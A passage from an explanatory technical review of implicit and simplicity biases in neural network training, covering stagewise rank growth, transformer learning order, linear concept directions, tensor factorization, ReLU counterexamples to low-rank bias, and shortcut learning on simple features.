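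This looks like the increase in rank in deep linear networks. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that ReLU networks increase in bottleneck rank, the smallest k for which the network's function can be split into two steps with only k numbers passing between them. Each step can be nonlinear, so a function of bottleneck rank one can be much more complicated than a rank-one matrix. No proof covers the later stages. In the experiments, the plateaus were more distinct with six layers than with four, which suggests that small initial weights may not be enough to produce clear stages.

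### Simple statistics first in transformers

For transformers trained on text, researchers usually measure simplicity in the data rather than in the weights. A model can first learn how common each word is, then how pairs of words depend on each other, then how larger groups do. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training follows this order.

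They trained a small transformer with four attention blocks to fill in missing tokens (words or parts of words) in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. To find out what it had learned, they made artificial copies of the data set that preserved dependencies among only a limited number of tokens. They generated each copy with a special attention model in which n layers can represent dependencies among at most 2^(n−1) + 1 tokens, which is three tokens for two layers and five for three.

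The transformer's loss was similar on all the copies for about the first 20 epochs, after which the losses separated. On copies with only low-order dependencies, the loss stopped improving after about 60 epochs, while it kept falling on copies with higher-order ones. The transformer had thus learned the simpler dependencies first. Rende and colleagues also cite Belrose and colleagues, who found that Pythia language models first learn the frequencies of single tokens and then those of adjacent pairs.

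The stages were much sharper in a controlled experiment. Rende and colleagues generated sequences of 20 tokens in which all dependencies involved four tokens at a time, and trained a three-layer version of their special attention model on them. The loss plateaued first at the level of the best model that uses only pairs, then at the level of the best model that uses groups of three, and finally fell to the level of the true four-token model.

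The layers also became active one after another, starting with the last. The lower layers affect the output only through the last layer's weights, so their gradients are zero when all weights are zero. The last layer can start learning at once because skip connections carry the tokens directly to it. Similarly, a layer in a deep linear network grows slowly while the others are small. But the layers of a balanced linear network grow together, whereas the skip connections here make the layers start at different times.

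The experiment on real text supports only the order of learning. The losses separated gradually, without the plateaus of the controlled experiment, and the theory did not predict when they would separate. The number of interacting tokens is also a different quantity from the rank of a matrix, so the result does not show that the transformer's weights went through the stages of a linear network.

### How concepts become directions

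Researchers also use the linear theory to model how networks represent concepts. In many trained networks, a concept corresponds to roughly the same direction wherever it appears. For example, the difference between the internal representations of "king" and "queen" is nearly parallel to the difference between those of "man" and "woman". *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) studies how this alignment develops during training.

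Yang and colleagues' model has two concepts, shape and colour. Subtracting the average representation of red circles from that of red squares gives a direction for shape among red objects, and the same subtraction for blue objects gives another. They call the cosine of the angle between these directions "abstraction". If the cosine is 1, the two directions are the same. Higher abstraction generally makes it easier for a classifier trained to recognise shape on red objects to work on blue ones.

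Abstraction depends on two modes of the hidden representation. One separates squares from circles. The other, the interaction mode, separates red squares and blue circles from the remaining objects, and so makes the shape direction depend on colour. If ν is the strength of the interaction mode divided by that of the shape mode, abstraction equals

(1 − ν)/(1 + ν).

Yang and colleagues solve the dynamics exactly for a linear network with one hidden layer, assuming symmetric data and an output layer that is always optimal for the current hidden layer. Each mode at first grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the product of its strengths in the inputs and the targets. If ν is 0.5 for the inputs and 0.08 for the targets, the interaction mode grows at 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04 times the rate of the shape mode. With small initial weights, the shape mode becomes large while the interaction mode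 is still negligible, and abstraction comes close to 1. Abstraction then falls towards 0.67 as the interaction mode grows.

Because networks learn strong modes first, a concept can also have a cleaner direction in the middle of training than at the end. The smaller the initial weights, the closer abstraction comes to 1 and the longer it stays there. With large initial weights, it never rises much above its final value. Depth increases abstraction if the targets have higher abstraction than the inputs, as they do here. Using three hidden layers instead of one raises the final value in the last hidden layer from 0.67 to 0.78.

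Yang and colleagues extend the equations to very wide two-layer nonlinear networks. With the S-shaped activation erf, the results stay close to the linear ones. With ReLU, abstraction depends more on the inputs and less on the targets, so the linear formula can be badly wrong. They also prove that erf and leaky ReLU never increase the size of abstraction and usually reduce it, so a concept direction is usually more consistent just before such an activation than just after it.

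They tested the predictions about training on small ResNets (convolutional networks with skip connections) that learned to recognise the shape and colour of objects in images. Over 20 random seeds, larger initial weights lowered the maximum abstraction, and greater depth raised its final value. Abstraction also increased from layer to layer. These effects match the linear theory in direction, but the experiments do not show that it predicts their size.

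Yang and colleagues ran their language-model tests on Gemma 4 E2B, an open model that was already trained. They used 18 bilingual concepts, such as the change from English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs for each. They removed the GELU activation from the block just before the representations they measured and reran the model without retraining it. Abstraction rose for all 18 concepts. The accuracy of linear classifiers on new examples stayed the same or improved for 17 of them, with an average gain of about one percentage point. The result fits the prediction that activations weaken concept directions, although the proof does not cover GELU. The experiment does not test the order or timing of learning, which would require measuring the same directions at many points during a language model's training.

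## Do nonlinear networks reach the solutions that linear theory predicts?

Nonlinear networks often learn low-rank features, as the linear theory suggests, but no one has proved that gradient descent generally produces them. In some small ReLU networks, it provably does not. A preference for simple solutions can also be harmful, because a network may rely on one easy feature and fail to use others that predict equally well or better.

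### What "rank" means for a nonlinear network

A deep linear network computes a single matrix, and that matrix has a rank. A nonlinear function has no single rank, so researchers use several substitutes:

| Notion | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Weight rank | Nonzero singular values of one layer's weight matrix |
| Feature rank | Independent directions among the hidden features of a set of inputs |
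| Tensor rank | Products of one-variable functions that add up to the function |
| Index rank | Input directions along which the output changes |
| Bottleneck rank | Numbers that must pass between two steps of the computation |

Index rank, tensor rank and bottleneck rank can disagree even for functions of two inputs. The function |x₁ + x₂| changes only along the direction (1, 1), so its index rank is 1. But if each input can be −1, 0 or 1, the function's nine values form a 3 by 3 matrix of rank 3, so its tensor rank is 3. The function x₁x₂ has index rank 2 and tensor rank 1. Both functions have bottleneck rank 1 because they have only one output.

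*Estimating the Effective Rank of Vision Transformers via Low-Rank Factorization* (2025) points out that different weight matrices in the same network may converge to different effective ranks.

### Tensors: where the linear equations carry over

The linear theory extends most directly to tensors, which are arrays with more than two indices. Razin, Maman and Cohen (2021), in *Implicit Regularization in Tensor Factorization*, treat a function of N discrete inputs as a tensor that holds one output for each combination of inputs. The training examples are then observed entries, as in matrix completion. The model is a sum of many components, each a product of N one-variable functions:

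f(i₁, …, i_N) = Σ_r w_r¹(i₁) ⋯ w_r^N(i_N).

This is a two-layer network whose hidden units multiply numbers together instead of applying an activation.

Each component consists of N weight vectors. If they start with equal lengths, the component's size u follows Arora and colleagues' equation for singular values, with N now counting input variables instead of layers:

du/dt = Nγu^(2−2/N).

Here γ measures how much the loss would fall if the component became stronger. The model therefore adds components one after another, as deep linear networks do.

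Razin and colleagues prove that as the initial weights shrink, the model follows the path of a single-component model for as long as desired. If all such single-component paths converge uniformly to the same fitting tensor, the full model also gets arbitrarily close to that tensor. The proof uses the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors, so its gradient is constant near the origin. The proof also requires one component's vectors to start more than (1/c)^(1/(N−2)) times as long as those of any other component, where c is the cosine of the angle between this component and the direction in which the loss falls fastest at the origin.

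For N = 4 and c = 0.25, this factor is 2. But for a random component of a 10 by 10 by 10 by 10 tensor, c is typically about 0.01, which gives a factor of 10. Ordinary random starts will rarely meet that condition, so the evidence for them is experimental. Razin and colleagues generated a rank-5 tensor of this size and trained a model with 1,000 components on 2,000 of its 10,000 entries. When the initial weights were small enough, only five components grew substantially, and the model reconstructed the tensor accurately.

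Razin and colleagues also tested whether real data have low tensor rank. They reduced MNIST images to black and white, so that each yes-or-no question about a digit corresponds to a tensor with 784 indices, one for each pixel. A rank-one tensor has about 1,570 degrees of freedom, far fewer than the 60,000 training images, yet it fitted the real data accurately and did well on test images. With random labels or random images, it did little better than a constant prediction. The experiment shows that rank-one functions can fit the data and generalize, but not that ordinary networks find them, because the researchers limited the rank explicitly.

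### One ReLU neuron

Even a single neuron with an ordinary activation can depart from linear theory. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, study f(x) = σ(w·x), trained by gradient flow from w = 0. If σ is strictly increasing, each target fixes the value of w·x, and if gradient flow fits the data, it reaches the weights with the smallest Euclidean norm that do so, as in least squares. With a ReLU, however, a target of 0 requires only that w·x is not positive.

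Their construction has three training inputs, (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with targets 16, 18 and 0. For any γ ≥ 0, the weights (5, −1, s) fit the data whenever s ≤ 0, and the shortest of these has s = 0. Gradient flow ends at a different s for each γ:

| γ | s at the end of training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | about −0.04 |
| 2 | about −0.11 |
| 5 | about −0.21 |

The difference arises early in training. The first two examples initially push w along (120, 20, 0), so w₂ becomes positive even though it must end at −1. If γ is positive, the third example then has a positive output, and its error pushes both w₂ and w₃ down. When w₂ + w₃ reaches zero, the ReLU makes this example's gradient zero, so w₃ stops changing.

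Now suppose that training always ended at the fitting weights with the smallest value of some function R(w). All four end points fit all four data sets, so R would have to be equal at all of them. Rotating the inputs rotates the end points, and scaling the targets scales them. By combining these changes, Vardi and Shamir prove that R must have the same value at every nonzero w, so it cannot express any preference. (They set the ReLU's slope at zero to a positive number, because otherwise training could never leave w = 0.)

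This means no exact rule can depend only on the weights, but an approximate one can. Vardi and Shamir prove that if gradient flow fits the data, it ends at most twice as far from its starting point as w*, the nearest weights that fit the data. Because a ReLU's output never decreases as its input grows, an output above its target means w·x is larger than w*·x, and correcting the error cannot move w away from w*. The end point is therefore no further from w* than the starting point was, and the factor of two follows from the triangle inequality. In the example, the weights for γ = 5 are only 0.1% longer than the shortest ones.

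A rule that also depends on the training data in some simple way remains possible. Vardi and Shamir extend the negative result to networks with one hidden ReLU neuron, vσ(w·x), where the only bias that a function of the weights alone can describe is toward layers of equal size. This extension relies on an assumption about the limit of small initial weights, which they support with simulations.

### Two ReLU neurons

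A network with one neuron cannot show whether training favors low rank, because no lower rank is available. Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, therefore study the next case, f(x) = Vσ(Wx), where W and V are 2 by 2 matrices. The two training inputs have length 1 and form an angle between 90 and 180 degrees. Their targets also have length 1 and point along different lines.

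V must have rank two to produce both targets, but W can have rank one, because its two rows can point in opposite directions so that each neuron is active on exactly one input. Timor and colleagues prove that whenever gradient flow from small weights fits the data, W has rank two.

A neuron that is active on only one input receives gradients only along that input, so its row of W turns towards the input and ends close to its direction. Since the two inputs are not opposite each other, the two rows of W are not opposite either. For suitable random initializations, Timor and colleagues prove that the solution is also far from rank one with at least a certain probability. This lower bound ranges from 1/8 to 1/2, depending on the angle between the inputs. In an experiment with an angle just above 90 degrees, 79 of 288 runs fitted the data, and none of them came close to a low-rank solution.

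The result refutes the idea that gradient descent always lowers the rank of weight matrices when it can, but it isn't a direct comparison with linear networks. A linear network has no low-rank solution to this problem, because fitting two independent targets from two independent inputs requires a product matrix of rank two. The low-rank ReLU solution also needs larger weights. At the angle in the experiment, its total squared weight is at least 5.6, compared with 4 when each neuron points along its own input. In this problem, a preference for small weights therefore works against low rank. The theorem doesn't cover wider networks, more examples, or inputs that form an angle of less than 90 degrees.

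### Small weights in deep networks

In deeper networks, small weights and low rank go together. Timor and colleagues consider data that a network with k layers can fit when each layer has a Frobenius norm of at most B. They then take a deeper ReLU network, with K layers, and look at the fitting weights with the smallest total square. For each layer, they divide the largest singular value by the Frobenius norm, which gives 1 for a rank-one matrix and 0.71 for a rank-two matrix with equal singular values. The average of this ratio over the layers is at least

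(1/B)^(k/K).

For k = 2 and B = 3, this bound is 0.58 with 4 layers, 0.80 with 10 and 0.96 with 50.

The proof assumes a single nonnegative output and at least one training input of length at most 1 with a target of at least 1. The shallow network can serve as the first k layers and compute the answer, so the remaining layers only have to pass on one number. Spreading the weight evenly across the layers brings the norm of each close to 1. But the layers' largest singular values must average at least 1, or the signal would shrink too much, so there is little room for other singular values. Because the bound is an average, the first few layers can still have high rank.

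The theorem applies to the smallest weights that fit, and nobody has shown that gradient descent with squared loss finds them. Weight decay penalises large weights, but it is explicit regularisation. Timor and colleagues prove a similar bound for classification, but it approaches only 0.71 because ReLU networks need two neurons to pass on a number that can be positive or negative. For classification, Lyu and Li's margin theorem guarantees only a stationary point, which may not have the smallest weights.

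*Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) covers functions with several outputs. It takes the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce a function and divides it by the number of layers, N. As N goes to infinity, the limit of this quantity lies between the function's Jacobian rank, the highest rank of its matrix of derivatives at any input, and its bottleneck rank. For a linear map, the quantity is the sum of each singular value raised to the power 2/N. Each nonzero singular value contributes 1 in the limit, so the sum approaches the map's rank. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) derives similar bounds for networks with skip connections.

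These ranks are uninformative for a function with one output, whose bottleneck rank is at most 1 however complicated it is. Parkinson, Ongie and Willett (2025), in *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models*, use the index rank instead. They add linear layers in front of a two-layer ReLU network, which doesn't change the set of functions it can compute, and train with weight decay. As the number of linear layers grows, the average squared weight per layer needed to represent a function approaches the function's index rank.

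One of their examples has almost the same geometry as the problem of Timor and colleagues. The target is 0 at the origin and 1 at the points (cos φ, sin φ) and (−cos φ, sin φ), where φ is less than 30 degrees. A multiple of |x₁| fits these points and uses only one input direction. Another solution has one neuron pointing at each of the two points, so it uses two directions. For φ = 20°, their formulas give the following costs:

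| Network | One direction | Two directions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra linear layer | 2.13 | 2.00 |
| One extra linear layer | 1.65 | 1.87 |

A single extra layer is enough to make the lower-rank function cheaper.

In experiments with 20 input variables, Parkinson and colleagues trained networks on targets that depended on one, two or five directions. Networks with linear layers needed fewer examples than those without to reach a low test error. They also identified the relevant directions more accurately and did better on inputs from outside the training range. Extra ReLU layers did not have this effect in a similar test, so adding depth does not always produce the bias that linear layers do.

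### Low-rank features in trained networks

The best-known experiments on the end point of training are in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2021). The paper used the last hidden layer's features to compute the similarity between every pair of test inputs, then measured the effective rank of the resulting matrix. Among networks trained to near-zero error, the deeper ones had matrices of lower effective rank. This held for ReLU, tanh, GELU and several other activations.

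The low rank does not come from gradient descent alone. Huh and colleagues drew 4,096 sets of random weights at each depth, and the deeper networks had lower-rank features before any training. In linear networks, the effect of depth also appeared with five other training methods, including an evolutionary algorithm and random search. These findings agree with Alexander and colleagues' later theorem that deep products of random matrices tend towards rank one. Huh and colleagues conjecture that as depth increases, a larger share of all possible weights gives low-rank features, so most training methods are likely to find such features.

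The starting rank also depends on the architecture. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) cites a 2020 result that features collapse towards low rank at initialisation in networks without normalisation, and that batch normalisation prevents this.

Adding ReLU layers changes which functions a network can compute, so the effect of depth is hard to isolate. Huh and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing each layer of a convolutional network with a product of several linear layers. On CIFAR100, using four linear layers for each original one raised test accuracy from 57.0% to 63.5%, while using eight gave 61.5%. On ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, doubling the layers of the eight-layer AlexNet raised accuracy from 57.3% to 59.1%. The gain was only 0.4 points for an 18-layer ResNet, and for ResNets with 34 or more layers, the expanded networks did worse than the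 originals.

The expanded network's features had lower rank, but that may not be why it generalised better. Penalising effective rank in the original network raised its accuracy on CIFAR100 by only 0.2 points, and penalising the nuclear norm raised it by 1.1. Arora, Cohen and Hazan found that extra linear layers also change the speed and path of training. In both the original and the expanded network, the effective rank of the weights fell and then rose, whereas linear theory predicts that the rank of a linear network starting from small weights rises in steps.

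More recent work tests narrower claims. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) finds that each gradient descent update to the first layer lies mostly in a low-dimensional subspace. This result describes the change in the weights, so a matrix that starts with full rank can still end with full rank. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* tests which solution training reaches in its simplified classifier. With ten classes, training often ended at a low-rank solution even though a higher-rank one had a clearly larger margin. This is good evidence that training can favor low rank over a larger margin, but the model's layers are still linear.

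### When the simplest feature is the wrong one

A bias toward low rank helps when the target has low rank, as in matrix completion and in the experiments of Parkinson and colleagues. The same bias can make a network ignore useful information. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data sets in which several features each predict the label. They call a feature simple if a decision boundary with few linear pieces is enough to predict the label from it.

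Shah and colleagues trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on a data set in which each example has 50 coordinates, and any one of them predicts the label perfectly. A classifier needs only one threshold to use the first coordinate, but four to use any of the others, because the two classes alternate across five bands in each of those. Shuffling all 49 harder coordinates between test examples had no effect on the networks' predictions, but shuffling the easy one reduced their accuracy to chance. When the easy coordinate was missing from the training data, the networks learned the harder ones and reached 100% accuracy.

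The same thing happened with images. Each example showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

Shah and colleagues also prove that a two-layer ReLU network relies mostly on the easy feature in a simplified version with one linear coordinate, one three-band coordinate and many noise coordinates. After a few steps of gradient descent, the network classifies almost perfectly, though its weights on the three-band coordinate have hardly changed. A likely reason is that a network with small initial weights first responds to the average of label times input. In the three-band coordinate, one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides, so this average is zero if the two sides are equally common.

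Relying on one feature makes a network fragile. If that feature stops predicting the label in new data, accuracy falls sharply, even though the ignored features would still predict it. Small deliberate changes to the input can also flip the prediction, because they only need to alter one coordinate. Training several networks and combining their predictions did not solve the problem, since all of them ignored the harder features. Adversarial training, which adds such altered inputs to the training data, did not solve it either.

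The bias can also lower accuracy on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues added noise to the easy coordinate so that it predicted only 95% of labels, while the other coordinates, now with seven bands each, still predicted every label. The networks still ignored these better features and reached about 95% test accuracy. They fitted more than 98% of the training examples, so they must have memorised many of those whose labels the easy coordinate failed to predict.

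These data sets show that the failure can be extreme, but not how common it is in practice. A network may also have learned a feature that its predictions don't use. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) cites evidence that networks trained on misleading correlations still capture the relevant features, and that retraining only the last layer on suitable data recovers them. It also cites a theoretical analysis of two-layer networks, which finds that the retraining works well only if the relevant features have little noise.

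Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, prove that hidden units starting from small weights first cluster around a few directions, whose number does not depend on the network's width. On data with an XOR-like pattern, the bias towards simple features becomes stronger later in training. Their experiments on images suggest that features from the middle of training can transfer better to new data than those from the end.

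The amount of data also affects which solution a network reaches. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to compressing the training labels, where the total length is that of the rule plus the corrections it needs. Suppose a simple rule is right 95% of the time and a perfect rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe. Correcting the simple rule takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the perfect rule gives a shorter total after about 3,500 examples. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks switched between features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

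By this account, more data can stop a network from relying on a simple feature only if a harder feature predicts better. In Shah and colleagues' first experiment, both features predict perfectly, so the harder one never makes up for its longer description. In their noisy experiment, the harder features predict better and should eventually make up for it as data grows. Yet the networks kept using the simple feature even with enough data to learn the harder ones when the simple one was absent. Networks may therefore need much more data to abandon a simple feature than to learn its replacement from scratch.
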